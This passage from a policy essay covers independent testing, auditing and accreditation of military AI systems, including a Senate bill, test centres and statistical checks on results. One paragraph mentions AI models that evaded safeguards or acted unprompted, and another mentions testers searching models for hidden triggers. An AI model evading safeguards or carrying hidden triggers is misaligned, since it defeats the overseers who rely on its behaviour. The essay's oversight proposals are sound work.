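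France can draw on an older institution, the Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE), its national laboratory for measurement and testing. *Envisioning a Thriving Ecosystem for Testing & Evaluating Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) groups LNE with NIST in a tradition that treats AI testing as a branch of measurement. LNE has run evaluations with French defence funding, including ones on recognising people in video and reading scanned documents. It also certifies the processes that companies use to design, evaluate and maintain AI. This certification can show that a company works carefully, but it does not measure how well any particular model performs.

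NATO's Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA) helps young companies develop technology with civilian and military uses. It gives them access to a network of test centres, mostly existing laboratories and ranges in member countries. A company could use one to test whether its drone survives cold weather and use the result to improve it, but each country would still have to decide whether to approve the drone.

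| Body | What it mainly tests | Does it test military use? |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Dangerous abilities of general models | It tests for threats to national security, but not whether a model suits a military task |
| NIST's platform | Image analysis in three civilian fields | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Dangerous abilities and safeguards of general models | No; this is the Ministry of Defence's job |
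| LNE | AI products and developers' processes | Sometimes, when a defence customer asks |
| DIANA's test centres | Prototypes from young companies | Yes, but to develop products rather than approve them |

### Early access under the 2026 executive order

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 gave national-security agencies a larger role in testing commercial models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) analyses how the order works. Several agencies develop secret benchmarks of hacking ability. The National Security Agency's director then decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the government asks the developer for up to 30 days' access before the first release to "trusted partners", which can include firms that run critical infrastructure. Developers take part voluntarily.

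Early access to a model can help a power company find weaknesses in its systems before attackers have it too. But every extra user makes a leak more likely, so the choice of partners matters. The order contains no criteria for choosing them, and the Federation of American Scientists fears that officials will favour firms with existing connections over smaller ones that need help more. The Federation proposes that NIST publish criteria based on what each firm does.

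It also objects that the NSA both helps set the standard and judges who meets it. An error might needlessly delay a harmless model or let a dangerous one go straight to the public.

Outsiders can learn little about how the arrangement works. The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final, but did not disclose the document, the measures or the starting date (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The administration later declined to give key documents to the non-profit Protect Democracy Project, despite an agreement that followed a lawsuit (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Keeping the questions secret prevents developers from training for the test, but that does not explain why the government must also withhold its procedures.

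### How a test centre earns trust

Ordinary laboratories face a similar problem, because a customer cannot easily check a measurement of blood chemistry or steel strength. Many seek accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. An outside accreditation body checks that a laboratory has competent staff, suitable methods, reliable equipment and good records, estimates the uncertainty of its results, and manages threats to its impartiality.

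Accreditation covers a stated list of tests. A centre's accreditation for measuring how many vehicles a recogniser finds in daylight drone images, for example, would not cover tests of language models. A developer's own laboratory can be accredited, so accreditation does not prove independence. It also does not show that a test is relevant to the buyer's mission.

Laboratories also check one another by measuring the same thing. A common test divides the difference between two results by their combined uncertainty:

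*E* = (*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>) / √(*U*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> + *U*<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup>)

Here *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> are the results, and *U*<sub>1</sub> and *U*<sub>2</sub> are the margins that each laboratory reports at about 95 per cent confidence. If *E* is above 1 or below −1, the stated margins probably do not explain the difference. Suppose one centre reports that the drone unit's software finds 91 per cent of vehicles, give or take 3 points, and another reports 84 per cent, give or take 4. Then *E* is 7/5, or 1.4, so somebody should investigate why the results differ.

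The centres might have counted half-hidden vehicles differently, or one might have used harder images. To find out, both should first run the software on the same sealed images. If the results now agree, the images caused the difference, and the unit has to decide which set looks more like its own patrols. (The formula assumes independent errors, so on shared images the centres should compare their answers one by one.)

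A centre that tests many suppliers has to protect its test images especially well, because one leak would spoil every later comparison. It also needs access to each model's internal workings to search for hidden triggers or design attacks tailored to a particular defence.

Before testing begins, the centre and its customer should agree on what the centre will publish and who can block publication. An unclassified summary could give the version tested, the conditions, the number of trials and the result, but leave out the images and the successful attacks. The centre's fee should be the same whether the system passes or fails. Even then, a centre that relies on one developer for most of its income may hesitate to upset that developer. It is safer for the buyer to choose the centre, pay it and commit to giving it several years of work.

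### Auditing the developer as well as the model

Some risks come from the company that supplies a model. If it guards its systems badly, an opponent could tamper with a model that passed every test. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside auditors check leading developers' safety and security claims, using secure access to non-public information. An auditor might examine the model's internals, its training records and the company's internal decisions, and interview staff.

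The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, they see more non-public information and examine risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier developers generally and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. The fourth would allow auditors to rule out significant deception by the company.

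Stating a level would help a defence buyer see how far a favourable report depends on the developer's honesty. Suppose an auditor reads a developer's summary of 50 security incidents and finds that the developer handled each one well. The auditor cannot tell from the summary whether any incidents were left out. A fuller audit would check for omissions by searching the developer's own logs.

Brundage and colleagues want governments to include audits in procurement, with especially strong requirements for areas such as defence. They also propose an accreditation programme and a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's status. Many contributors work for organisations that evaluate or audit AI, so they have an interest in more auditing, but the proposed safeguards would also apply to those organisations.

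An audit of this kind would complement military testing without replacing it. For example, it could establish that a developer protects its model from theft, but the brigade would still have to test whether the model can summarise the brigade's reports.

### Research centres as assessors

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres check models against the executive order's secret benchmarks. Its candidates include the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a centre run by the non-profit MITRE. The Pentagon would assign the task to one centre, and the developer would give that centre access to the model. The centre would test the model on isolated computers, keep full logs and send the government a secret report. The NSA director would still make the final decision.

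For each standard, the centre would report that the model exceeds the threshold, that it does not, or that the result is undetermined. The third option is valuable because small tests are often inconclusive. Suppose the threshold is success on 50 per cent of hacking tasks, and a model completes 24 out of 40, or 60 per cent. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 45 to 74 per cent, which includes the threshold, so the centre should report "undetermined". If the model completed 120 out of 200, the interval would run from about 53 to 67 per cent, and the centre could report that the model exceeds the threshold.

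Federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs) suit this work because they have cleared staff and special access to government data. They must also be free of organisational conflicts of interest and may not compete with industry for most government work (MITRE's *FFRDCs—A Primer* (2025)). MITRE runs such centres and naturally presents them favourably, but these restrictions are real conditions of their operation.

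The centres don't depend on the developer's money, but they do depend on the government's, so the Federation goes too far in concluding that they have no stake in the outcome. If the Pentagon is keen to adopt a model, its sponsored centre may feel pressure to favour it. A sponsor can also stop funding a centre, as happened in 2025 when the Institute for Defense Analyses' support contract stopped. A multi-year contract with a right to send findings to Congress would reduce these risks.

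The Federation suggests planning for $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year afterwards, though it says the Pentagon and the centres would need to make a formal estimate. Even the highest figure is only a quarter of the $300 million a year that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth expected to save by reorganising the operational test office. The proposal is worth trying in a one-year pilot, which the Federation offers as a cheaper option.

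### A national laboratory or a duty to report

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* contains a larger plan for a new research centre under the Commerce Department. Gruetzemacher and colleagues had suggested a similar national centre in 2024. It would have its own powerful computers and be a leader among many testers.

A permanent laboratory could develop better test methods, which a contractor hired for one evaluation has little reason to do. It could also outlast changes of policy if Congress gave it a legal basis. The House Science Committee has considered a more modest step, legislation that would establish an AI centre at NIST and have it measure national-security risks (House Science Committee (2026)). But a new laboratory would take years to build, and one under the Commerce Department would still need the armed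 forces to supply missions, data and users. The Pentagon could assign work to existing centres much sooner.

Vincent reports that Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand's bipartisan Senate bill on reporting by AI contractors would cover companies that have Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million and meet other conditions. The companies would have to disclose their security measures, who can access their models' parameters, and past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted unprompted. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that the information was still accurate and complete.

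They would also have to report national-security incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours of discovery. They would have to report serious weaknesses or worrying behaviour within seven days of discovering that the problem was "material", so a company could delay a report by taking a long time to decide whether it was.

This information would be very useful to testers, who could turn each reported failure into a new test. A reporting duty would cost little to add to independent testing, but it would be a poor substitute for it because the company decides what to look for. A developer that releases a model every month could also release three between certifications. The drone unit's supplier would probably be too small for the bill to cover, so the unit should put similar duties in its contract.

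### Five objections

Secrecy is a common reason for keeping tests in-house, since sharing details of real missions and known weaknesses with more people increases the risk of a leak. But cleared staff can work on government computers, and a developer can let a few auditors read sensitive records on its premises. The harder problem is that secrecy can also hide poor testing. Gruetzemacher and colleagues warn against exempting systems from testing on national-security grounds. When the public cannot see a result, a second cleared tester or a congressional committee should be able to.

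An outside tester also adds a step, and the Federation of American Scientists accepts that its plan would take extra time. If arranging a contract took 12 of the 30 days allowed for early access, the centre would have 18 left for testing. Agencies can avoid most of this delay by agreeing on the contract, computers and tests before a model arrives. Such preparation will not shorten the flights needed for a live trial of a new aircraft.

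A certificate can remain valid after the model it covers has changed. If a supplier updates its model every month and a certificate lasts a year, the certificate will describe an old version for about 11 months. Brundage and colleagues recommend that every finding state the conditions under which it holds and expire automatically when those conditions change. The drone unit's approval already works this way, since it covers one version of the software.

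A developer might also shop for a lenient tester. Suppose 70 of 100 systems are good, and a careful tester passes 95 per cent of the good systems and 10 per cent of the bad ones. About 67 good systems and 3 bad ones pass, so a buyer can be 96 per cent confident in a pass. Suppose instead that each developer can try five such testers, whose errors are independent, and show the buyer only a passing result. Nearly all the good systems will pass at least once, but so will 41 per cent of the bad ones (1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>). Confidence in a pass drops to 85 per cent, even though every tester was honest and careful.

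The buyer can prevent this by choosing the tester, or by requiring developers to register every test before it starts and disclose every result. Brundage and colleagues also propose standard terms for hiring auditors, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms.

The hardest objection to answer is that outsiders do not understand the mission. Accreditation will not teach a laboratory's staff how tired analysts work on a night shift. The drone unit should therefore specify the operating conditions, label doubtful vehicles and supply the analysts for trials, while an outside centre keeps the images sealed and calculates the score. The centre should be free to add conditions the unit has overlooked, but neither should be able to change the pass mark after seeing the results.

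### Matching testers to systems

A research centre or military test agency should lead the independent testing of an image recogniser, because the testing mainly requires sealed, realistic images. A military test agency should lead for autonomous vehicles and aircraft because it has the ranges and crews. For a language model, a civilian institute can test the general model once for many users, but each headquarters needs a military test team to check how the model performs on that headquarters' own tasks. In each case, the other testers can support the lead.

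| Tester | Image recogniser | Autonomous vehicle or aircraft | Language model for analysis or planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Finds faults during training, without seeing the final test images | Runs simulations and early hardware tests | Tests every version and reports known failures |
| Military test agency | Runs live flights and trials with analysts | Leads range trials and tests how people take back control | Leads trials with staff, using their own tasks and documents |
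| Civilian government institute | Develops methods of measurement | Develops methods of measurement | Tests the general model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards |
| Research centre funded by government | Keeps the sealed images and calculates the score | Checks the simulator and the safety monitor | Builds secret test tasks and attacks the system |
| Commercial laboratory | Repeats routine tests after updates | Tests parts for heat, vibration and interference | Audits the developer's safety and security claims |
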